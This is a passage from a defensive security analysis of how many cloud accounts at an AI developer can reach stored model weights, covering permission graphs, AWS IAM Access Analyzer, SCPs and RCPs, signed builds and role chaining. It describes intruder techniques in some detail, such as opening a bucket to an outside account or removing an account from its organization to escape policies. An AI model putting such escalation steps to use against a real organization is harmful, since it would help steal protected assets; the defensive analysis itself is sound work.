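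None of these reports describes the theft of model weights. The attacker in Sysdig's case listed the victim's custom AI models and training jobs, and left a script in the victim's storage that would have downloaded a model checkpoint to a GPU server if it found one. Brucato and Clark report no such download, but say the attacker ran commercial AI models at the victim's expense and briefly rented a GPU server on its account. ShinyHunters published the Commission's data because publicity is part of extortion. A thief who wanted to run a stolen model privately would have reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not know it had anything to disclose.

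## How do you count the accounts that can reach the weights?

A bucket policy might name only two accounts, even though someone could also reach the weights through the management account, a delegated administrator, a build system or an image registry. To find every account that can reach the weights, a reviewer can draw the company's accounts as a graph and trace the links backwards from the weights. With a dozen accounts, this takes a few minutes on paper. Deciding which links to draw is harder, and existing tools help with only part of it.

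### Searching backwards from the weights

In this graph, each point is an account. The reviewer draws an arrow from one account to another if someone who controlled the first could use it to take control of the second. Read access is enough for an arrow to the weight account, because a thief only needs to read the weights. The graph is directed, which means that each arrow works in one direction. For example, a build account may control a reader account that has no control over it.

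An account can reach the weights if any sequence of arrows leads from it to the weight account. The reviewer finds these accounts by working backwards:

1. Make a list that contains only the weight account.
2. Add every account that has an arrow to an account already on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

In mathematical notation, the list starts as R₀ = {Weights}, and each round produces Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {a : a → b for some b in Rₖ}. The search always ends, even if accounts trust each other in a circle, because every round except the last adds at least one new account and the company has a limited number of them.

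A single backward search from the weights finds every account that can reach them. To get the same list with forward searches, the reviewer would have to run one from every account. A forward search is useful after a break-in, because it shows everything an intruder in one account could reach.

The first list should also include any other account that holds a usable copy of the weights.

### Accounts or roles?

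A graph of accounts can overcount those that can reach the weights. Suppose the reader account contains ModelServer and another role, BillReader, which can only view bills, and that a cost-monitoring account can assume BillReader. If the reviewer draws an arrow for every trust relationship, the graph shows a path from the cost-monitoring account through the reader account to the weights. But someone acting as BillReader can't assume ModelServer, so the cost-monitoring account can't reach the weights by that path.

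The reviewer could instead draw an arrow only where one account fully controls another. This removes the false path, but also some real ones. For example, the contractor who could change ModelServer's software controlled only one program in the reader account, but that was enough to get the weights.

A graph of roles is more precise. Each point is a role or a user, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first can act as the second. BillReader and ModelServer are separate points with no arrow between them, so the cost-monitoring account is no longer counted. After the search, the reviewer counts the accounts that contain the roles and users found in the search.

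However, a graph of roles can undercount the accounts that can reach the weights if it is built only from the policies on who may assume each role, because someone can take over some roles without assuming them. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TAC*, went through the documentation for more than 14,000 AWS operations and found five ways for one identity to gain another's permissions.

| Way of gaining permissions | Example |
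|---|---|
| Permission request | A user attaches a more powerful policy to herself |
| Permission delegation | Someone updates a CloudFormation template, and the update gives a program a different role |
| Permission inheritance | Someone adds a user to a group that has more permissions |
| Code execution | Someone changes the code of a program that runs with a powerful role |
| Credential takeover | Someone creates a new key for an existing user |

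Hu and colleagues derived 219 templates from these. Each template names two types of identity and the operations that can pass permissions from one to the other. Of the 219, 149 involve delegation and 42 involve code execution, and a reviewer who read only trust policies would find neither method. These counts show how many templates there are to check, not how often each method works in practice.

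Permissions that allow such takeovers seem to be common. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined serverless applications, which run on services like Lambda, and found that 93 (18.8%) had permissions an intruder could use to gain more power. Only 19 needed those permissions. The figures don't show how many of the 93 had a more powerful role within reach, so they don't measure complete paths.

It seems better to overcount the accounts that can reach the weights. A reviewer can check a doubtful path by reading a few policies and cross it out if it is false, but nothing alerts the reviewer to a path that was left out.

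### An example with twelve accounts

The example below shows a hypothetical AI developer's accounts. Someone has already checked that each arrow is a real path, so a graph of accounts is precise enough.

| Account | What it can do | Round in which the search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stores the weights | Start |
| Training | Reads Weights | 1 |
| Inference | Reads Weights | 1 |
| Deployment | Administers Weights, Training and Inference | 1 |
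| Management | Reaches every member account | 1 |
| Identity | Reaches every member account through IAM Identity Center | 1 |
| Registry | Supplies container images to Training and Inference | 2 |
| Build | Controls Deployment, Registry and the pipeline that configures Management | 2 |
| Research | Can change Build | 3 |
| Security, Logs and Sandbox | Nothing that leads to the weights | Never |

The first round finds the five accounts with a direct arrow to Weights. The second adds Registry, because its images run in Training and Inference, and Build, because it controls Deployment and can change Management through the pipeline. The third adds Research. A fourth round finds only Management and Identity, which are already on the list, so the search stops.

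Eight of the 11 other accounts can therefore reach Weights, though its storage policy names only Training and Inference. The reviewer would probably have expected Deployment and Management to be among them. Research is more surprising because nothing in Weights, Training or Inference mentions it.

The count excludes Security because this developer's security tools can read only configuration. If one of them could also read and decrypt stored data, the count would rise to nine. It would also rise if Sandbox could upload images to Registry, which a carelessly copied repository policy might allow.

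### Which links are worth removing?

The developer now makes four changes, one after another.

| Change | Accounts that can still reach Weights | Count |
|---|---|---|
| None | Training, Inference, Deployment, Registry, Build, Research, Management, Identity | 8 |
| Remove Deployment's role in Weights | The same | 8 |
| Require outside approval for what Deployment and Registry send to Training and Inference | Training, Inference, Build, Research, Management, Identity | 6 |
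| Move the organization pipeline out of Build | Training, Inference, Management, Identity | 4 |
| Put Weights, Training and Inference in their own organization | Training, Inference, and a new Management and Identity | 4 |

Removing Deployment's role in Weights leaves the count at eight, because Deployment also administers Training and Inference, which can both read the weights. The change is still worthwhile because the role is a full administrator, and without it an intruder in Deployment can no longer directly rewrite Weights's policies or delete its logs.

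Deployment and Registry each still have one arrow to Training and one to Inference. If someone outside these accounts has to approve every change that passes along those four arrows, an intruder in Deployment or Registry can't get further alone. Build can no longer use those two accounts either, but it stays on the list because its pipeline configures Management. Research stays because it can change Build.

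Moving the pipeline into Management removes both, as long as only people already trusted there can change it. Moving it to a new account would make the count five, because that account could also reach the weights.

None of these first three changes reduces the count much on its own. Removing Deployment's role leaves eight accounts, and so does moving the pipeline. Requiring approvals leaves seven, because Registry drops out of the count but Deployment still has its role in Weights. A security team that tried one change and saw little difference might wrongly give up on all of them. Combinations are easy to test on paper first.

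Together, the three changes remove six arrows. The count reaches four only if all six are removed, because each one leads either to Weights or to an account that can still reach it.

The developer could reduce the count to six accounts with less work by cutting only Build's three arrows, to Deployment, Registry and Management. Build and Research could then no longer reach the weights, but Deployment and Registry still could. That might be the better set of six if hundreds of people use Research and only a few use Deployment. But a build system has to put its software somewhere, so in practice cutting the arrow to Registry would also mean adding an approval.

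The last change moves three accounts into a separate organization, which needs its own management account and Identity Center account. The developer now has 14 accounts. The number that can reach the weights is still four, but none of those four is shared with the rest of the company. The old Management and Identity accounts served everyone, so employees had reasons to use them that had nothing to do with weights. An intruder who takes over the old Management account can no longer affect Weights, as long as the earlier changes are still in place.

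### How likely is a break-in?

The count doesn't measure how likely an intruder is to get into one of these accounts. If, for illustration, each account had a 2% chance of a break-in each year, independent of the others, the chance of at least one break-in among n accounts would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 14.9% for eight accounts and 7.8% for four. It is only 4.0% for the two accounts in the storage policy, so a developer who relied on that policy for the count would underestimate its risk.

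An intruder could also break into Weights itself. Including it raises the two main figures to 16.6% and 9.6%.

The accounts share people, laptops, a sign-in system and software packages, so their risks are not independent. A tampered scanner like the Trivy release in the European Commission case could expose, on the same day, every account that ran it. If each of the eight accounts has a 2% chance of being broken into in a year, the chance of at least one break-in is between 2% and 16%. It would be 2% if all eight were always broken into together, in which case removing four accounts wouldn't change it, and 16% if no two were ever broken into in the same year.

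A middle case is more realistic. Say there is a 1% chance each year that something shared exposes all the accounts at once, and each account also has a separate 1% chance of being exposed. The chance that at least one account is exposed in a year is then 8.6% with eight accounts and 4.9% with four. Removing accounts reduces only the separate risk. To reduce the shared risk, the developer would have to share less between accounts. The separate organization does this, a benefit the account count doesn't reflect, but the benefit is much smaller if the new organization uses the same company directory for sign-in.

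The arrows make the accounts dependent too, since an intruder who breaks into Build can go on to take over Deployment and Registry. The 2% must therefore cover only break-ins that start in the account itself. If it also included intruders who came from another account, the formula would count the same attack more than once.

The accounts probably don't have equal chances either. If Research had a 10% chance and the other seven had 1% each, the average would still be about 2%. The combined chance would be 16.1% for all eight accounts and 3.9% for the four that remain after the changes. This improvement is larger than before, mostly because the changes remove Research. Which accounts the developer removes may therefore matter more than how many.

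The formula also assumes that an intruder in any of the accounts will reach the weights. From Research, this takes at least three steps, and someone might notice any of them. The percentages are more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting a theft.

### What IAM Access Analyzer reports

NetSPI's tester used IAM Access Analyzer to find a role that any AWS account could assume. The service already reported access from outside an organization, and in June 2025 AWS added findings about access from inside it. The customer chooses important resources, and the service lists the users and roles in the organization that can access them.

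This is much better than reading the bucket policy because, according to AWS, the service evaluates the resource's policies together with each principal's own permissions, permissions boundaries, SCPs and RCPs. If the bucket policy names the whole Training account, the findings should show which users and roles in that account have permission to read the weights, information the weight account's own policies don't contain.

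The internal findings don't cover organizations with more than 70,000 principals, counting users and roles together. A company with 500 accounts would reach that limit with an average of 140 principals in each account. The 12-account developer is far below the limit, but a large cloud customer with a research division might be near it. If that customer exceeded the limit, a separate organization for the weights would probably bring the relevant accounts back under it.

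Only the management account or a delegated administrator can run the analysis across the whole organization. AWS says that an analyzer restricted to one account considers only the users and roles in that account. Without help from a central team, the weights team would therefore see no users or roles in Training or Inference. The service also works separately in each AWS region. It scans every 24 hours, so it could miss access that somebody added and removed between scans.

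The internal findings cover storage buckets, database snapshots, and the tables and streams of DynamoDB, an AWS database service. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access* lists roles and encryption keys only under external access. The internal findings can therefore show a customer who inside the organization can read the weights bucket, but not who can assume the WeightReader role or decrypt with the key.

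### Does it follow role chains?

AWS's descriptions of internal findings don't mention role chaining. In its announcement, AWS wrote that the service would "surface all IAM users and roles that have access". AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* refers to any "possible access path" between a principal and a resource. Either phrase could cover Priya, who can get the weights by assuming three roles in turn.

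Other details suggest that IAM Access Analyzer doesn't follow role chains. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* describes complex access paths as those where identity policies and resource policies combine to give a principal access. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer error findings* mentions analyses that fail for a "specific principal-resource pair". The analyzer therefore seems to check whether each principal can access each resource directly, without accounting for other roles the principal could assume first.

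If so, the service would report WeightReader but not Priya. In the 12-account example, it would list roles in Training and Inference that can read the bucket, along with administrator roles in Weights. Deployment, Management and Identity use some of those administrator roles, so a reviewer who checked who can use each role would find these three accounts. The reviewer would still not find Registry, Build or Research.

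A developer can test whether the service follows role chains by creating an empty bucket, a role that can read it, and a role in another account that can only assume the first role. If the findings list both roles after the next scan, the service followed the chain.

The external findings can help fill the gap. Each analyzer has a "zone of trust", either the organization or a single account, and the external findings cover access from outside that zone. If the zone is only the Weights account, another account counts as external even when it belongs to the same organization. The service also analyzes trust policies and encryption keys for these findings, and AWS doesn't charge for them.

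A developer could run such an analyzer in every account and treat each finding as a possible arrow. Findings in Weights would give much of the first round of the backward search, findings in the accounts listed there would give much of the second, and so on.

Some arrows would still be missing. AWS doesn't report access by its own services, so Identity's power over the other accounts may not show up. Registry's arrow to Training would be missing too, because no policy in Training lets Registry in. The analyzer also has no information about the users and roles in an outside account, so its results don't show whether anyone there could use the access.

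If a key's policy doesn't let the analyzer's own role read the key's settings, AWS also reports an error and can't fully analyze the key. A developer that restricted the weights' key to ModelServer and a few administrators might see this error. The developer can let the analyzer read the key's policy and grants without allowing decryption.

### Research on permission graphs

Some tools do follow several steps. Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, translated an organization's policies and the effects of selected AWS actions into logical formulas. A program called a solver then looks for a sequence of permitted actions that ends at a target, such as reading a file in a particular bucket. If the user doesn't specify where the intruder starts, the solver can find every principal that has such a sequence. This answers the same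 question as the backward search, but for individual principals.

In one example, a bucket policy lets only department 1's roles read the files and explicitly denies everyone else. An administrator role in department 2 can manage other roles in that department but can't change itself. It can still reach the files by creating a more powerful role, which can then delete the bucket policy. Someone who read only the bucket policy or only the administrator role's policy would probably approve it.

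A security team at a large financial institution tried the tool on policies for about 100 accounts that were not yet in live use. It asked 141 questions about who could reach a target, and 99 produced results. About 60% of the sequences had only one step, and some of these belonged to people who were supposed to have access. Only two sequences had five steps. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half of the findings needed fixing, and report that changing one policy usually removed most of the sequences to a target.

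That last result is more encouraging than the 12-account example, where no single change removed more than one account. The two are compatible because one policy can create many arrows, so changing it can cut many at once. Shevrin and Margalit also counted sequences rather than accounts, and an account that loses most of its routes to the weights can still reach them through one that remains. Each of the bank's questions concerned a target in a single account, so the result may not apply to a developer whose paths run through several accounts.

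The tool can't show that a target is safe, because Shevrin and Margalit searched only for sequences of up to ten steps and the solver could use only the actions they had described to it. The tool was reasonably fast, taking about six and a half minutes on a laptop to find a two-step sequence that they had planted among 80 accounts.

Hu and colleagues followed permissions through a graph instead. Their program gives each identity the permissions of every identity it can act as. It then checks whether the intruder's new permissions open another route, adds that route, and repeats until nothing changes. Their main example, based on the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, is a short role chain in which a server's role can assume a second role that can read the storage.

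They compared the program with three existing tools. PMapper draws a graph of which users and roles can act as one another, while Pacu and Cloudsplaining look for known patterns of dangerous permissions.

| Tool | Missed in 500 artificial cases | Missed in 31 public cases | Missed in 2 real companies' configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0% | 0% | None |
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | Both |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | Both |
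| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | Both |

Hu and colleagues found that PMapper missed delegation, code execution and credential takeover entirely. This is direct evidence that a graph of roles undercounts the accounts that can reach the weights. PMapper still did better than the other two tools, which suggests that following several steps is useful even when the graph is incomplete.

TAC's perfect score deserves some caution. A language model wrote the 500 artificial cases from AWS's documentation and published attack techniques, and Hu and colleagues used much of the same material to write their templates. There were only two real configurations, but they are better evidence because both contained paths of at least five steps. TAC took less than 40 seconds to process the larger one. For very large companies, Hu and colleagues suggest dividing the graph by account or organizational unit, but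 they haven't tried this yet. Dividing it could hide the paths between accounts that a team protecting model weights most needs to see, unless the program rejoined the parts afterwards.

They also built a version for outside auditors. An AI developer may not want to give another company a complete description of who can reach its weights. This version lets the developer disclose only some of its users, roles and services, and decline to answer individual questions about their permissions. After up to 100 questions, the program still missed 27% of the artificial cases, about as many as Cloudsplaining missed with full information. It found the paths in both real configurations within 60 questions. An auditor could use it to find problems, but a search that found none would be weak evidence that none exist.

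*Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) describes another graph method. In its example, a simulated AWS organization with 250 users and 45 roles, a developer who should see only test data can reach live data through role chaining. The method reportedly takes less than a second. A simulation can't show how often such paths exist at real companies.

All of these methods analyze the permissions that exist at one moment. In *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, Parisel (2026) tracked the permissions of programs and other non-human identities over time at one large customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Some identities repeatedly returned to the same sets of permissions, and Parisel argues that this reveals lasting patterns of growing power that a single snapshot misses. One Azure customer is limited evidence for AWS, but the same problem could occur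 there. If a deployment role had access to Weights for only an hour during each release, a reviewer who counted at any other time would miss its account.

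## Which controls break a trust path, and what do they leave open?

Each arrow in the 12-account example depends on a policy or program that somebody can change, so the developer can cut a path in many places. A cut lasts only until somebody reverses it, and administrators of the management account can reverse several of AWS's strongest controls. Those administrators may be the people the developer was trying to keep out.

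### Conditions in trust policies

If WeightReader's trust policy names only ModelServer, it blocks every other role in the reader account. Conditions can narrow the policy further, and AWS describes one that accepts callers only from the company's own organization. This would guard against serious mistakes, such as an engineer letting a personal account assume a role. It does little in the 12-account example, because Research, Build and Management all belong to the organization. A stricter condition accepts callers only from one organizational unit, which might hold just Training and Inference. An administrator in the management account could still move another account into that unit.

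Another condition accepts requests only from certain network addresses, such as the company's office network. AWS points out that this condition limits where someone can assume the role from, but not where they can use the credentials afterwards. A thief who copied WeightReader's credentials from Priya's laptop could use them anywhere until they expired. To prevent this, the developer would also have to put the condition in WeightReader's permission policy or in an SCP. An intruder on one of ModelServer's own servers would pass both checks.

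AWS suggests using explicit denials for rules that should never have exceptions. If a colleague later adds a second role to WeightReader's trust policy, the denial still blocks that role. But anyone who can edit the trust policy, including every administrator of the weight account, can delete the denial.

These conditions cause almost no trouble until a role changes. If someone deletes and re-creates ModelServer, AWS rejects all other edits to WeightReader's trust policy until someone removes the old role's ID. Servers that start in the meantime can't load the model.

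Bucket and key policies have the same weakness, because the weight account's administrators can change both. They do block the read itself, and a key policy that lets only WeightReader decrypt is a good obstacle.

### How do SCPs and RCPs combine with other policies?

AWS describes SCPs as limits on principals and RCPs as limits on resources. Both are attached from outside the weight account, so even a full administrator of that account normally can't change them.

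When ModelServer reads a file directly from the weights bucket, its access is the overlap of four sets:

allowed = P ∩ B ∩ S ∩ R

P is what ModelServer's permission policy allows, and B is what the bucket policy allows. S is what the SCPs on the reader account leave open, and R is what the RCPs on the weight account leave open. The decryption request has to pass the same test, with the key policy in place of the bucket policy.

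AWS evaluates service control policies (SCPs) and resource control policies (RCPs) differently. SCPs must allow an action at every level from the organization's root down to the account. AWS attaches a policy called FullAWSAccess at each level by default, so most companies leave it there and add denials. RCPs have a similar default policy, which nobody can detach, according to AWS's *RCP evaluation*. Companies can therefore use RCPs only to restrict access, and a denial at any level blocks a request.

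A company can also replace FullAWSAccess with a list of permitted services. AWS says this stricter approach might fit highly regulated and sensitive workloads. It seems to fit a weight account, which may need only storage, encryption, identity and logging. An intruder who became an administrator there couldn't start a virtual machine or a Lambda program that runs as WeightReader. A reader account needs far more services, and somebody would have to update its list whenever engineers adopted a new service.

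The two policy types apply to different callers:

| Who asks for the weights | Do the organization's SCPs apply? | Do RCPs on the weight account apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A role in the weight account | Yes | Yes |
| A role in another member account | Yes | Yes |
| A role in the management account | No | Yes, judging by AWS's wording |
| A role in an account outside the organization | No | Yes |
| A service-linked role | No | No |

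An intruder can get around an SCP by using an outside account. Wiz's *How to use AWS Resource Control Policies* gives the example of a company that uses an SCP to stop anyone from deleting the files in an important bucket. An intruder who controls the company's account rewrites the bucket policy to give an outside account full access, then deletes the files from that outside account, which the SCP doesn't cover. The intruder could read weights the same way if they could also change the key policy. An RCP prevents this because it applies to the bucket no matter who makes the request.

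SCPs are more useful on the reader account, where they can stop its roles from using storage outside the organization. That would prevent the contractor from making ModelServer copy the weights into a private bucket, but not from sending them over an ordinary internet connection.

### Does an RCP restrict the management account?

AWS doesn't explicitly say whether RCPs restrict callers from the management account, but its documentation implies that they do. According to *Resource control policies (RCPs)*, these policies affect "principals trying to access resources in a member account", whether or not the principals belong to the organization, and the only exempt callers are service-linked roles. Resources in the management account are also exempt, but the weights are stored elsewhere. An administrator who requests the weights from the management account under her own identity should therefore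 be subject to the RCP.

In an older copy of the page, AWS wrote that the resource control policies of the caller's account apply, which would have let the caller through. In the newer copy, the policies of the resource owner's account apply instead, which matches the examples in both copies. A developer could confirm this with an empty bucket in a test account.

The most common kind of RCP would let her through anyway. It blocks callers from outside the organization by checking the organization's ID, and AWS notes that this check also covers the management account. To keep her out, the RCP has to name the principals it admits. For the weights, it could contain two denials:

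- Nobody except WeightReader, and the role that uploads new weights, can use the bucket's files or decrypt with the key.
- Nobody except ModelServer can assume WeightReader.

The second denial is possible because RCPs cover the Security Token Service, which issues role credentials. An administrator using the default organization role could still add herself to WeightReader's trust policy, but this RCP would prevent her from getting around the key policy that way. The developer could also forbid principals in the management account to assume the default role in the weight account.

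An RCP can't stop anyone from editing a role, because AWS doesn't list IAM among the services RCPs support. An SCP can restrict such edits by letting only one closely guarded role change the others in the weight account.

The sample RCP in AWS's *Effectively implementing resource control policies in a multi-account environment* exempts AWS services because many roles are meant for services to use. If the developer copied that exemption, someone who can edit WeightReader could make it trust Lambda and then run a program as WeightReader. The exemption is unnecessary here because only ModelServer needs to assume WeightReader.

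According to AWS's *DetachPolicy*, only the management account or a delegated administrator can detach an organization policy. A full administrator of the management account can therefore detach the RCP and then take the weights. Detaching an SCP takes effect immediately, so an alarm would go off only after she had access.

The RCP is still worth having. Most identities in the management account shouldn't be able to change policies, and the RCP stops those identities completely. A full administrator has to make a conspicuous change first, such as detaching the policy. Being able to detach it is also useful if a badly written version locks everybody out of the weights.

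### Services that bypass both policies

A service-linked role has whatever permissions its service needs, and neither an SCP nor an RCP can reduce them. The main danger is someone who can direct the service. For example, even if an SCP forbids everyone to create roles in the weight account, when an Identity Center administrator assigns a new user to that account, Identity Center can still create a role for the user through its service-linked role.

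The new role isn't exempt, however. The user's session is an ordinary role session, so the RCP should deny her access to the weights even if her new role is a full administrator. This makes the RCP one of the few controls that limit Identity Center without turning it off.

An RCP wouldn't stop a service from copying the files through a service-linked role. The developer should check which services have trusted access and turn it off for those it doesn't need, though it would then lose central management of whatever those services did.

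### What do organization policies cost?

A mistake in an RCP could stop every new server from loading the model. Wiz notes that RCPs have no trial mode that shows what a policy would block. When Wiz tested them, soon after their release, the error message showed only that access was denied, so an engineer on call might not think to look for an RCP. AWS advises checking the logs for existing access first and attaching the policy to test accounts before important ones.

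Size limits shouldn't be a problem. On May 15, 2026, AWS (2026) doubled the number of SCPs a company can attach at each level to 10 and the maximum length of each to 10,240 characters. RCPs have lower limits, which Classmethod's *AWS Organizations' RCP Quota Has Doubled, So I Checked the 2,000 Limit* (2026) gives as five at each level, including the default one, and 5,120 characters each. That leaves about 20,000 characters for the weight account alone, which is plenty for a rule that names three or four roles.

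Letting a member account manage an organization's policies can increase the number of people who can remove them. Tenable's *2.1.5 Ensure delegated admin manages AWS Organizations policies* describes a security check that expects a company to manage its policies, including attaching and detaching them, from a member account. This keeps people out of the management account, but an intruder in the delegated account could then detach the policies that protect the account storing the weights.

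Withholding permission to detach SCPs isn't enough, because someone who can edit an SCP could delete its denial and leave it attached. AWS publishes a sample policy that lets a delegated account create, edit and delete SCPs but not attach or detach them. AWS warns that this account can edit policies created by any account in the organization, including the management account.

AWS also recommends deploying RCPs through a company's existing deployment pipeline. In the earlier example, thirty infrastructure engineers could change what the pipeline did. If the same pipeline manages the RCP that protects the weights, any one of them could remove that RCP unless someone else must approve the change.

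### Approval by a second person

Priya can assume Deployer at any time, although she needs it only when a release goes wrong. Under a temporary-access system, she would have to request permission, and a colleague would have to approve it. A program would then grant the permission and withdraw it after an hour. Unless her permission was already active, a thief with her password would also have to deceive the colleague to get into Deployer.

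The program that grants access to the weights must be able to grant it to anyone, so its account also counts as one that can reach them. If the program runs in the tooling account, an intruder there might be able to approve their own request.

Withdrawing the permission doesn't end a session that has already started, and that session can last up to 12 hours if the role allows it. The developer should therefore shorten the role's maximum session length. ModelServer can't depend on a person to approve access each time a server starts, so its access has to stay permanent.

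Requiring approval for changes can also protect the policies. AWS suggests that companies requiring two people to approve SCP changes consider the same rule for RCPs, but gives no evidence of how well this works. The rule seems sensible, but if only the code repository enforces it, an administrator who can detach the policy directly can bypass it.

The company could take that permission away from every person in the management account and leave it only with the pipeline. It would have to use permission policies, because SCPs don't apply to that account. The root user could still detach the policy, so one person could keep the root password and another the MFA device. This would slow the response to emergencies, which is probably acceptable for a policy that should rarely change.

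### Signed builds

A second approval can also break the path that runs through software. In a signed build, someone attaches a cryptographic signature to the finished container image, and the reader account runs only images with a valid signature. An intruder who can write to Registry could still replace ModelServer's image, but the servers wouldn't run the replacement.

How much a signature check helps depends largely on who holds the signing key. If the build system signs everything it produces, an intruder in Build gets a valid signature too. The signature should come from people or a system that Build can't control. The check also has to be outside Deployment's control, since an account that administers Inference could turn it off.

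A signature shows who approved the image and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the software is safe. The altered version of Trivy reached the European Commission through normal updates, and a developer could build a similarly altered package into its own image and sign it without noticing the change. An intruder could also make the servers run an older, validly signed image with a known flaw, unless the check rejects old versions. The template that controls what servers do at startup needs the same protection. Signing also delays urgent fixes, especially if the person who has to approve them is unavailable.

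A simpler control can reduce the number of accounts able to upload images. RCPs cover Amazon's container registry, so an RCP on the Registry account could forbid uploads by anyone except the build role. It would block uploads from Sandbox even if someone had copied a repository policy that allowed them.

### Should a company forbid role chaining?

Trend Micro advises companies not to use role chaining at all, and rates it "High (not acceptable risk)". It argues that chains make permissions hard to understand, so a mistake in one can give someone access nobody intended, as Priya's route to the weights illustrates.

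Trend Micro proposes copying the second role's permissions to the first role and removing the first role's permission to assume the second. This would let ModelServer read the bucket directly. Reviewers would have one fewer chain to check, but an intruder acting as ModelServer could still read the weights. Merging all three roles in Priya's chain would be worse, because Deployer would then have permanent permission to read the weights. Trend Micro acknowledges that merging roles requires care to avoid excessive privileges.

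A ban would also stop a lot of normal work. Employees who sign in through a company directory or Identity Center are already using a role, so assuming another role creates a chain. Build jobs and servers usually start with a role too. If the developer denied role chaining everywhere, a build job couldn't assume CDK's deployment role, a central security scanner couldn't enter the accounts it checks, and ModelServer couldn't assume WeightReader.

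The company could continue this work by creating IAM users, since a user who assumes a role isn't chaining. But those users would need permanent keys, and attackers got in with leaked user credentials in the intrusions that Sysdig and Datadog described. Trend Micro itself lists temporary credentials as a benefit of chaining.

Even Trend Micro's instructions for finding role chains would miss most of these cases. The search starts from each IAM user and looks for a role that the user can assume and that can assume another role. A company whose employees all sign in through Identity Center may have no IAM users, so the search could find nothing even though most of its employees chain roles every day.

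A narrower rule could apply only to roles that can enter the weight account:

- Only listed roles can assume a role in the weight account, and an RCP enforces the list.
- No person or other role can assume a listed role that servers use. Its trust policy admits only the AWS service that runs the servers.
- People who have to enter the weight account use a separate role, with approval and a required source identity.

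This permits the link from ModelServer to WeightReader but breaks Priya's chain one step earlier, where Deployer assumes ModelServer. Other teams can still chain roles. An SCP on the reader account should prevent people from editing ModelServer's trust policy, or an administrator there could let Deployer assume ModelServer again.

The rule would stop the deployment tool from testing a new server's permissions the way it does now. The developer could instead give the tool a test role with the same permissions on a bucket of dummy files, though keeping this setup up to date takes some work. The rule wouldn't stop the contractor, who changes ModelServer's software without assuming any role.

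### What happens when an account leaves the organization?

SCPs and RCPs protect the weight account only while it belongs to the organization. In 2026, AWS published two warnings about attackers who take over a member account and remove it from its organization. Suppose an intruder becomes the weight account's administrator, but the RCP stops them from reading the files. If they can make the account leave, perhaps by accepting an invitation to an organization they control, the RCP no longer applies. They can then edit WeightReader's trust policy and use the role.

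AWS recommends an SCP that prevents member accounts from leaving the organization, and calls it the "highest-impact, lowest-effort control" against this technique. The SCP works because it still applies to the account when the intruder asks to leave. AWS also advises companies to limit who can change policies or assume other roles, so that fewer stolen identities can be used to gain permission to leave.

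In the second warning, AWS suggests attaching this SCP to the units that hold production and development accounts. It also describes a "transition" unit without the SCP, where the management account can put an account that has a good reason to leave. A developer should check that the SCP covers the unit containing the weight account. The developer probably doesn't need a transition unit, since the management account can remove a member account directly. For the same reason, the SCP doesn't stop an intruder in the management account from removing the weight account.

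The same post claims that a member account's root user can bypass SCPs. But AWS's main documentation says SCPs apply to those root users except for a short list of tasks, which doesn't include leaving an organization. The documentation is probably right, though deleting the root credentials is still sensible.

AWS's first warning also lists accepting an invitation to another organization among the events a company should investigate. The weight account has little reason to accept one, so the developer could add an SCP that blocks this too.

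Wiz also suggests copying an RCP's restrictions into the account's own policies before the account moves. The developer could keep these copies in the bucket, key and trust policies permanently, so that an intruder who took the account out of the organization would still have to edit them. This would only delay a full administrator, but an intruder with fewer permissions might not be able to make the edits.

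### Would a separate organization help?

A developer that doesn't want to rely on the company's main management account can move its weight and reader accounts into a separate organization. The old management account and its delegated administrators then lose their authority over those accounts. Some trust paths can remain after the move, and people can recreate others.

| Existing path | What the move does | What could keep it open |
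|---|---|---|
| Old management account | Ends its authority over the moved accounts | A role that still trusts its account number |
| Old Identity Center account | Ends its power to assign people to the moved accounts | A shared company directory |
| Old delegated administrators | Ends their services' authority over the moved accounts | Roles those services already created |
| Build and Registry | Nothing, if the readers still run their images | Continued use of the same build system |
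| Staff who administer both organizations | Nothing | One stolen laptop or password |

The default organization role in the first row trusts the old management account by its account number, and moving an account doesn't rewrite its trust policies. If the developer transfers the existing weight account without deleting this role, administrators of the old management account can still assume it. AWS tells customers to update policies that contain the old organization's ID after a transfer, but a search for that ID would miss this role because its trust policy contains the account number instead. It seems safer to create new accounts in the new organization and copy the weights into them.

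If both organizations use the same directory, its administrators might be able to add someone to the group that manages the weights, which could undo much of the separation. The developer could use a second directory for the few people who need access, but it would then have to maintain another set of logins and remove people from that directory too when they leave the company.

The build system is harder to duplicate. A developer could run a second one just for the software that handles weights, but the two would still share many packages and much of their source code. Requiring an independent approval for each image is probably cheaper.

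The move makes some simpler controls stronger. An RCP that blocks everyone outside the organization did little before, because Research and Management were inside it. Once they are outside, the same policy stops their roles from assuming WeightReader or reading the bucket. IAM Access Analyzer would also report any remaining access from the old organization as external.

A planned move of an account out of the organization makes it harder for the company's security team to monitor the weights. The move cuts off the old organization's central log and GuardDuty monitoring, just as an attacker's removal of the account would. According to AWS, the company's billing alerts also stop covering the account. This could matter for a reader account, where a sudden rise in cost may be the first sign that an intruder is running the model.

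The new organization can set up its own versions of these tools and send copies of its logs to the old security team, which then needs no role in the new organization. But someone has to watch the new alerts, and a small weights team may not have anyone on duty at night. A separate organization is therefore a better choice for a developer that can staff it properly. Otherwise, the weights might be safer where an experienced security team already monitors them, with a strict RCP to keep most of the company out.

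## Do Google Cloud and Azure have the same trust paths?

Google Cloud and Azure, Microsoft's cloud, have most of the same trust paths as AWS, but one default is reversed. In a new AWS account, other accounts can't read the storage until something in that account grants them access. On Google Cloud and Azure, access granted higher in the resource hierarchy, perhaps years ago, applies to new storage as soon as it exists.

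### How access passes down in Google Cloud

Google Cloud's nearest equivalent of an AWS account is a project. Google Cloud's *About resource hierarchy* describes a tree with the organization at the top, optional folders below it, and then projects, which contain the buckets and virtual machines.

Administrators give access by attaching an allow policy at any level of this tree. The policy grants roles, which in Google Cloud are bundles of permissions rather than identities that someone assumes. According to Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control*, people's access to a resource is the union of what its own policy grants and what it inherits from higher levels.

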